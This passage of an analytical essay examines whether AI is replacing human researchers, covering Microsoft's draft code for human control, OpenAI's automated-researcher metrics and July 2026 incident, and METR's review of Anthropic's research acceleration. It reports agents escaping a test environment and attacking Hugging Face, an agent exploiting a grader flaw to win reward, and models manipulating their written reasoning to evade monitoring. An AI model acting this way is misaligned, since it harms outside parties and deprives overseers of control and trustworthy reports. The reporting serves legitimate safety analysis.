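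*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* makes the related argument that discovery without human judgment would lose its purpose, because what scientists study and what they count as a breakthrough depend on human needs and priorities. Trees, for example, have no interest in climate research. This is a good argument for letting people choose the questions and decide which answers matter. It is a weaker argument for having people do the experiments, because a cure that an AI found alone would matter just as much to the patient.

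*Where we're at*, a post to an academic mailing list, describes a test of the alternative. Its writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do a piece of independent research without interrupting. The agent worked for about an hour and produced a paper. The writer found it boring and thin, with experiments in only one domain, but could find no major errors and thought that several conferences might well accept it. This is one reader's opinion of one paper, which was not peer reviewed, but it illustrates why Weston and Foerster say they want better research and not simply more papers. An acceptable paper adds little to what people understand if nobody especially wanted to write it or was curious about its question.

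Unlike the case from performance, these arguments give a reason to keep people in research after they have stopped improving the results. They don't show that replacing researchers makes a catastrophe more likely. How much progress is worth giving up to keep people involved depends on values, and someone waiting for a treatment may judge it differently from someone who loves doing research.

### Microsoft's promise of service

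Microsoft has adopted a version of the service goal as company policy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, announced a new research team there and promised AI that would always work "in service of" people. He wanted systems built for particular problems, with limits on their autonomy. His main example was medicine, where a Microsoft system solved 85% of very difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. He expected narrow systems like this to be easier to contain than one that can do everything. Until shortly before the announcement, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence and limited the size of the models it could train, as Fortune (2025) reported.

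Suleyman's plan differs from the Meta proposal in two ways. Weston and Foerster accept a self-improving superintelligence as the end point, while Suleyman has called a system that improves itself, sets its own goals and escapes human control "the anti-goal," according to NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control* (2026). He also does not claim that the safer route is faster. He concedes that less safe superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to overcome this. The chess example supports his account better than it supports a promise that safety and speed go together.

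The company has since explained in more detail what it means by service. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation in September on a draft code of conduct for its models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers, and that they should fail a task rather than break a rule. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did the opposite. Microsoft also wants to rule out communication that people cannot understand, including messages between agents. This would make automated research easier to follow. Microsoft accepts that the code may make its models less general, autonomous or capable.

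So far this is mostly a plan. Microsoft had not used the code to train its existing models when it published the draft, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Suleyman told Reuters that the code would shape the training of future models after six weeks of public feedback, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. The company also plans to evaluate 15 behaviors. Its published examples are synthetic conversations, which are better evidence of how a model answers a user than of how an agent behaves during a week of unsupervised experiments.

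Meanwhile, Microsoft has been competing hard on capability. Ali Farhadi, who leads its superintelligence team, called AI self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Suleyman told staff in October that Microsoft had a base model stronger than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. That claim rests on Microsoft's private tests.

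The word "service" can cover AI that replaces workers, since an AI that does an accountant's work serves her clients and may still replace her. At Microsoft's 2026 developer conference, Suleyman said the company's AI would "serve humans, not replace them." The company also released Microsoft Discovery there, a platform on which people deploy agents that generate and test scientific hypotheses in a continuous loop, as TechRadar's *Microsoft AI CEO outlines hopes to build "humanist superintelligence"* (2026) describes. A few months earlier, in an interview quoted in *AI's superintelligence gamble*, Suleyman had predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months.

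Suleyman's preference for narrow systems also offers less protection when the narrow subject is software. A cheap and capable coding model can do much of the daily work of AI research, whereas a diagnostic system can be superhuman without helping to build its successor. InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) reports that Microsoft released a coding model in November that, in the company's own tests, reached 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at a twentieth of the price. The same month, *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported Suleyman's warning that AI improving AI is a dangerous capability.

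## OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research program, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. By March 2026, Pachocki, the chief scientist, was describing "a whole research lab in a data center," as Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

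On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had its research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction," including some that would take an experienced person a few days. This resembles the earlier example of the researcher who writes a brief and hands it to a group of agents. People still have to find the problem and define it well.

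OpenAI is less precise about the 2028 system. It wants a researcher "that can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment." The change from direction to supervision may matter, because someone who directs research decides what to work on, while a supervisor might only watch and step in when something looks wrong. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. On that reading, people would no longer choose the work but would still judge it and be able to stop it. The system would not fully replace human researchers, as long as its supervisors could follow what it was doing.

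### How much the agents work

OpenAI has published the kind of data that Sarma and colleagues found missing across the industry. The best-known figure is that by mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and the total includes agents that other agents launched. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

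Kahn took the figure to mean three days of research output for every day that people work. But it measures the agents' running time, which Jungco (2026) puts at 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human workday in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. A researcher could reach most of that total by leaving one agent on around the clock. An hour counts the same whether the agent finds a bug or makes no progress. Each extra agent may also add less than the one before. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who has criticized OpenAI's numbers in the most detail, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with the hardest ones.

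The company updated its figures on November 18. By October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). On a five-day week, that would be about eight agent-workdays per human workday. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Someone who keeps 16 agents busy throughout an eight-hour day has half an hour for each, so these figures may be better evidence about oversight than about replacement.

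Spending has grown quickly too. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*. OpenAI calculates them at the prices it charges customers, so they measure use, not the company's costs. It also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The figures show that staff want the agents, but not whether an agent did a colleague's job or one that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

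Two small surveys get closer to that. In one, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. At the milestone that Cotra calls parity, losing the AI would hurt more than losing all the people, so by these researchers' estimates their agents are well short of it. Their answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and a team that lost 40% of its people would probably try to keep those best at directing agents.

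In the other survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This compares two kinds of help for researchers, so it doesn't show whether AI could replace the researchers themselves.

### What the agents do

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work to see what researchers hand over to them. It used a classification of AI research from Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI trends. The six phases are deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, most of the tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, particularly technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

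This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities, but it is weak evidence because token counts measure length rather than importance. A three-word decision such as "Drop the project" can matter more than a thousand lines of code. An agent's ranking of forty ideas could settle what a team did for the next month and still add little to the count of planning tokens. A better test would be how often researchers follow an agent's recommendation when they would have chosen something else.

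The clearest case of replacement in the September data is agents taking over help that colleagues gave each other. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers presumably get answers faster from an agent, but the people who ran the sessions may now hear less about recurring problems.

OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, so a good deal of the agents' success was joint work. The count does not separate typing "yes, continue" from rescuing a failing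 experiment. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may be where researchers' judgment matters most.

The November update reports how often agents finished tasks on their own. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even the longest tasks in these figures are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition of an intern. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

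Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions. They succeeded less often at launching training runs (35%), building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models (29%), and writing the software that runs finished models (25%). Amdahl's law implies that the tasks agents still do badly will increasingly limit the speed of the whole process.

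When OpenAI asked its researchers where its recent advances had come from, they mostly credited people but had begun to credit AI too. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the main ideas in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Several complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking, but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

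So far, this automation has come with only a modest change in measured progress. OpenAI's internal index of model capabilities has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The two indexes use different tests, so this small gap may not reflect a real difference in progress. However, research can take months to reach a finished model, and most of the growth in agent use is too recent to show up in these figures.

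### Sixteen minutes or four hours?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a much less impressive result from the same data. He estimates that agents can succeed 80% of the time at real research tasks inside OpenAI only if the tasks are no longer than about 16 minutes, even after he allows for vague instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Forecasters often rely on tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. Extrapolating from those tests gives a limit of nearly nine hours, 33 times as long.

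His 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% on tasks of up to four hours are compatible because they describe different levels of reliability. Which level matters depends on whether a person is checking the work, so the same agent can be very useful as an assistant but far too unreliable to replace a researcher. Suppose a project has ten steps, an agent succeeds at each 80% of the time, and one undetected failure ruins the result. If a researcher catches every failure and has the agent try again, it will need 12 or 13 attempts on average to complete all ten steps. If nobody checks and the agent can't spot its own mistakes, the project will succeed about 11% of the time.

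Naam's comparison also has a weakness. METR had expected agents to do worse on real work than on its tests, partly because experts who know a company's code can do a task much faster than the skilled outsiders METR timed. If researchers give better agents vaguer or harder problems of the same length, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved.

Naam is also skeptical about where the trend leads. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. According to noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead expects a sudden jump. AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years, and Patel thinks AI research resembles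 mathematics because both have many easy gains for a system that can keep searching indefinitely. If so, a slow trend over five months is a poor guide to the next two years. But a mathematical proof can be checked as soon as it exists, while testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment.

### Reasons for building it

OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper for people everywhere. It also hopes an automated researcher could work on alignment and on defenses against dangerous AI, a goal that dates back to its 2023 Superalignment project.

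Pachocki also gives a competitive reason for steering OpenAI's research toward recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he believes is the only way to stay at the frontier. The company thinks it could make its models better at mathematical research, for example, but has given that a lower priority. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for protection against other AI.

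Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Like Clune's argument that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, Pachocki's is strongest if other developers would build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI did, but OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI admits it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI." It can't assume safety work will keep up, and more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Its main monitoring method has been to read the reasoning that models write out as they work. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing any.

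In November OpenAI added that its reports "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI." This is hard to reconcile with its chief scientist directing research toward RSI, unless the company means to stop partway. OpenAI has said it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough, but it hasn't said how much of the research loop it wants to leave to people. According to the personal newsletter post *2027*, OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" in AI self-improvement that same month.

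### The July incident and the pause

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took a difficult security test that required them to exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden answers. Some of the tasks had no known solution. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that the agents kept looking anyway, and that some searched online for answers or tried to work out how the test operated. They escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Pachocki notes that they respected one limit, not tricking people into helping them, but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned.

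The investigation also identified a less obvious failure. OpenAI had told an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, used it to access the original package, copied that into its answer and received a high reward. Anyone who looked only at the score would have counted this as a success.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them, on its latest models intended for release, but other research continued. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used for Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

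So people could still stop the work, at least after the damage was done. The staff time OpenAI recorded for safety and alignment also rose by 77% between January and September, through hiring and transfers, and grew faster after the incident.

### Where the computing power went

On August 7, OpenAI added a second restriction, requiring its researchers to run Astra in more secure environments because early evidence suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking. During the next week, the number of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

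These percentages imply that for every 100 GPUs in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, about 25 were running Astra-class models and 75 were running other models. A week later, the numbers were roughly 10 and 87. The restriction had cut the work on Astra-class models by more than half, but the total by only about 2%.

OpenAI's explanation is that researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra, which matches what staff told the company. The data cover only one company, one kind of training and the week after one restriction, and they don't show what the other projects were for. Experiments on a weaker model may also teach researchers less about the next frontier model, so moving 85% of the computing power doesn't necessarily preserve 85% of the progress. But a training method that works on the weaker model could well carry over to the frontier model.

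If OpenAI wanted fewer experiments with a possibly dangerous model, the restriction worked. It would be a poor way to slow AI development as a whole, because a company that paused its strongest model could still use all its chips and have its agents improve the tools and methods for the next one. A slowdown meant to give safety research time to catch up would have to restrict the company's total computing power or what it is used for.

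Even a limit on computing power would not account for progress from better methods, which automated researchers are supposed to find. In late November OpenAI proposed that developers instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and published its own figures as a first step. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of four means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as guessing among four equally likely options. Pachocki hopes the measure could support shared limits on how fast developers proceed.

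A cap on perplexity would be easy to get around, even without cheating. Perplexity covers only a model's initial training, and the scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in OpenAI's own figures, because nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. A cap set near GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress.

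## Anthropic: faster progress while people still direct the research

Anthropic let outsiders collect their own figures on how much AI was speeding up its research, whereas OpenAI chose which figures on its automated research to publish. Staff of the testing nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They reported on November 5 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff told them that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, rather than from AI doing research on its own.

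Anthropic's research seems to have sped up considerably while people still directed it, but the strength of that conclusion depends on evidence that is mostly not public.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic's information, which included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and records of how efficient the company's training methods had become. METR also had headcounts, code counts, spending on agents, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. It interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic kept some particularly sensitive subjects out of the interviews and withheld a small amount of other information.

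In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the data.

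Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, since competitors would want a list of what worked. But the redactions let the company under examination decide what the public could check, a few weeks before it planned to sell shares.

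KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. METR also needs their cooperation for investigations like this one, but it published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including criticism of the company's own account of its progress.

### Two years of progress in one

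The main evidence left after the redactions is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. When the scores are plotted against time, the slope shows how fast the models are improving.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings 22.8 months of progress at the old pace, which METR rounds to two years, and the confidence interval gives a range of 18 to about 34 months. The calculation assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. It overstates the acceleration if points have become easier to gain as scores rise, and understates it if they have become harder.

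METR's broader best estimate was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team did not entirely agree.

Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so tests of public models alone would have missed part of the acceleration.

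A more basic limit is that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Models could be improving twice as fast at coding problems and no faster at deciding which project deserves a month of work. METR thinks the index could also understate the speedup. Scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

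Faster progress makes oversight harder even if people supervise every step. At 1.9 times the old pace, models advance as much during a three-month safety study as they used to in nearly six months, so the study's results may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

### Where the speed came from

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez recounts in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but do not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

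The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not the speed itself. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, which leaves 0.18 for all other causes. Without the added help from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate, so that help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

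This calculation assumes that the causes add up. If they multiply each other's effects, AI's factor is closer to 1.7. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025, which is already part of the old rate. AI's effect would be larger if measured against a company that used no AI.

Little public evidence supports the 80%. The acceleration began around when Claude, Anthropic's model, became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the timing as evidence. Staff also described how AI had changed their work, and one researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

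Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model, Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's overall gain.

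Code counts are less subjective, but they need interpretation too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In an analysis that gives his own opinion, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. If Claude writes 200 lines to do what a person would do in 100, half of the extra code is no gain.

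### People still direct the research

METR's finding about assistance bears most directly on whether replacing researchers is a separate danger. One argument against replacement is that people would no longer limit the speed of research once AI does all of it. At Anthropic, people still limit that speed, yet progress has accelerated. The company therefore has less time to test each advance, and governments have less time to respond, even though AI has not replaced the researchers.

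"Assistance" is a broad term here. A researcher who sends ten ideas to Claude and keeps the one that works has delegated the experiments, much like the researcher in the earlier example who left her agents running overnight.

Staff are in a good position to know who did what, though they may overrate their own part. Their account fits that of OpenAI's researchers, who credited people with most of the main ideas behind recent models. It also fits METR's conclusions, which McCandlish summarized as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, and researchers described early examples in several parts of the training process.

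Anthropic expects people to remain in charge for some time. According to The Decoder, the company has outlined three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI makes research far more efficient while people still direct it, so that 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic places itself on the second path, but it has already found that human code review is a bottleneck, as Branwen's argument about the drawbacks of human steps would predict.

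### Has progress really doubled?

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the same scores that progress sped up to about 1.4 times its earlier rate. Mythos, one of the models on the line, came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Suppose a company's index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19 points in the latest year. If 5 of those 19 points came from such a jump, the underlying rise was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate.

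METR's finding about computing power does not fully address his objection. Anthropic's computing power could have grown steadily but reached its models in a few large steps, one of which fell within the single year METR measured. The unreleased models are better evidence against his objection. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but the internal models that followed make that much harder to believe. METR also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two.

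Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but Ord has no way to check Shlegeris's reply.

Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. If it was catching up, part of the acceleration would be weak evidence of AI's effect on research, because a company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually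 slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

It would help to know how often Claude succeeds at real research tasks inside Anthropic. Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks, but he makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not published comparable detail, though it has shared a great deal with METR.

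The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is strong, but the evidence that its pace has doubled is weaker, because the evidence that would settle the question is secret. Even Ord's figure would mean almost 17 months of progress at the old pace every year.

Some researchers have made forecasts that go well beyond what METR measured. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build it within the next year at about one in three. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in that finding, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the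 investigation. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's research work by how much of it Claude does. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude does a piece of work from beginning to end while people supervise, a level Anthropic labels AL4. Even at this level, Claude does not replace researchers, because a person is still responsible for judging the work.

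Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This is a practical way to grade so much work, but the grading model may share the blind spots of the model that did it. For example, it might credit Claude for a project that a researcher had rescued with one suggestion. People could test this by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing the model's grades. Grading errors probably don't explain all of the rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, but the exact figure is less reliable.

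A rough calculation suggests that the 26% of work led by Claude cannot by itself explain the near doubling of speed that staff described to METR. Suppose the index measures the time that people would have needed for the work, and that people's time is what limits progress. If Claude's 26% now took people no time, they could spend all their hours on the other 74%, and the company would move 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. That is an upper limit, because supervision takes time, and it is well short of 1.9. Work led by Claude could still explain a sizable part of AI's contribution, unless supervising it takes a lot of time or it is less important than the rest of the work.

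The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was, but companies probably automate the easiest work first. However, AI has often gone quickly from poor to excellent results on research skills that once looked difficult. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. But it is much easier to check whether a model has reproduced a known result than whether it has chosen the right new one to look for.

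### A threshold for speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI research. Rodriguez describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

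The threshold concerns speed, so Anthropic could cross it with a person involved at every step. But UA.News relayed a TechCrunch report under the headline *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which readers could easily take to mean AI improving itself without people.

A threshold for speed makes sense because it became clear early in the year that relying on full automation as the warning sign was dangerous. Anthropic published a risk report in February, and in May METR (2026) judged that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR found something close to this at Anthropic six months later. METR's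 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the evidence in February was not public either.

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering events up to July 15. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low," but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests of research tasks, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the report but did not, as thezvi observes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

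METR later read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the published statement was accurate but gave readers little indication that the figure was so close to 2.

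Whether Anthropic has now crossed the threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR's figure of 1.9 is Anthropic's speed relative to its own past, while the sentence in the August report is about its speed relative to a company with no AI help. By the calculation above, AI's recent contribution alone is a factor of about 1.6, so Anthropic could be moving almost twice as fast as before and still believe that AI had not doubled its speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

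No available measurement can distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and its looser range is even wider. A company that waits until it is sure it has passed two will probably add its safeguards late. It would be safer to act once two is a plausible estimate, which it was by August.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also had to discuss the threshold with investors. It publicly filed its registration statement, which a company must publish before selling shares, on October 26 and amended it on November 2, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic amended the statement again on November 10, with a share price that would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion.

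Secondhand accounts of what Anthropic told investors differ. According to UA.News, the company said in an amended filing that it might soon reach the threshold with future models, that it had not identified any current model as having passed it, and that it was still evaluating the data. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic declared in its latest filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current speed and what it expected from its next models, and said that it was evaluating the implications. Neither account dates the filing it describes. The company may have changed its position between amendments, or the two writers may have read a cautious passage differently.

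According to UA.News, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognized significant acceleration right away and might fail to do so again. METR's review shows that this danger was real, although companies list many unlikely dangers in documents like this to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The same account includes Anthropic's clearest reported statement on replacement. The company does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. It is considering a policy change that would preserve human control. Anthropic therefore sees an additional danger in removing people from research that AI has already accelerated. But the statement covers only what would be safe at present, and Anthropic has not promised to keep people in the process. The statement also depends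 on what counts as "meaningful" oversight, since people can approve work they are unable to judge.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to go further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads "closing the loop," or recursive self-improvement, as the company's core business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it would lose to rivals without it. This is a critic's summary of a long document, but it fits the company's behavior. In September, while METR was still at work inside Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if others do too.

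McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its speed, its position on the threshold, and new safety and security measures. The measures will matter more than the exact speed, because people at Anthropic can direct research that moves twice as fast only if they have the time and means to check it.

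## Why the last human step matters: models of speed and feedback

The time that people at Anthropic and OpenAI spend directing and checking research also limits how much AI can speed it up. If a company removed the last of those human steps, its research might go somewhat faster, or it might begin to accelerate by itself. The outcome depends on how slow the human steps are and whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier.

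### The bottleneck formula

Branwen's argument about the cost of human steps used a simple version of Amdahl's law, in which the machine's part of the work takes no time at all. The full version is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

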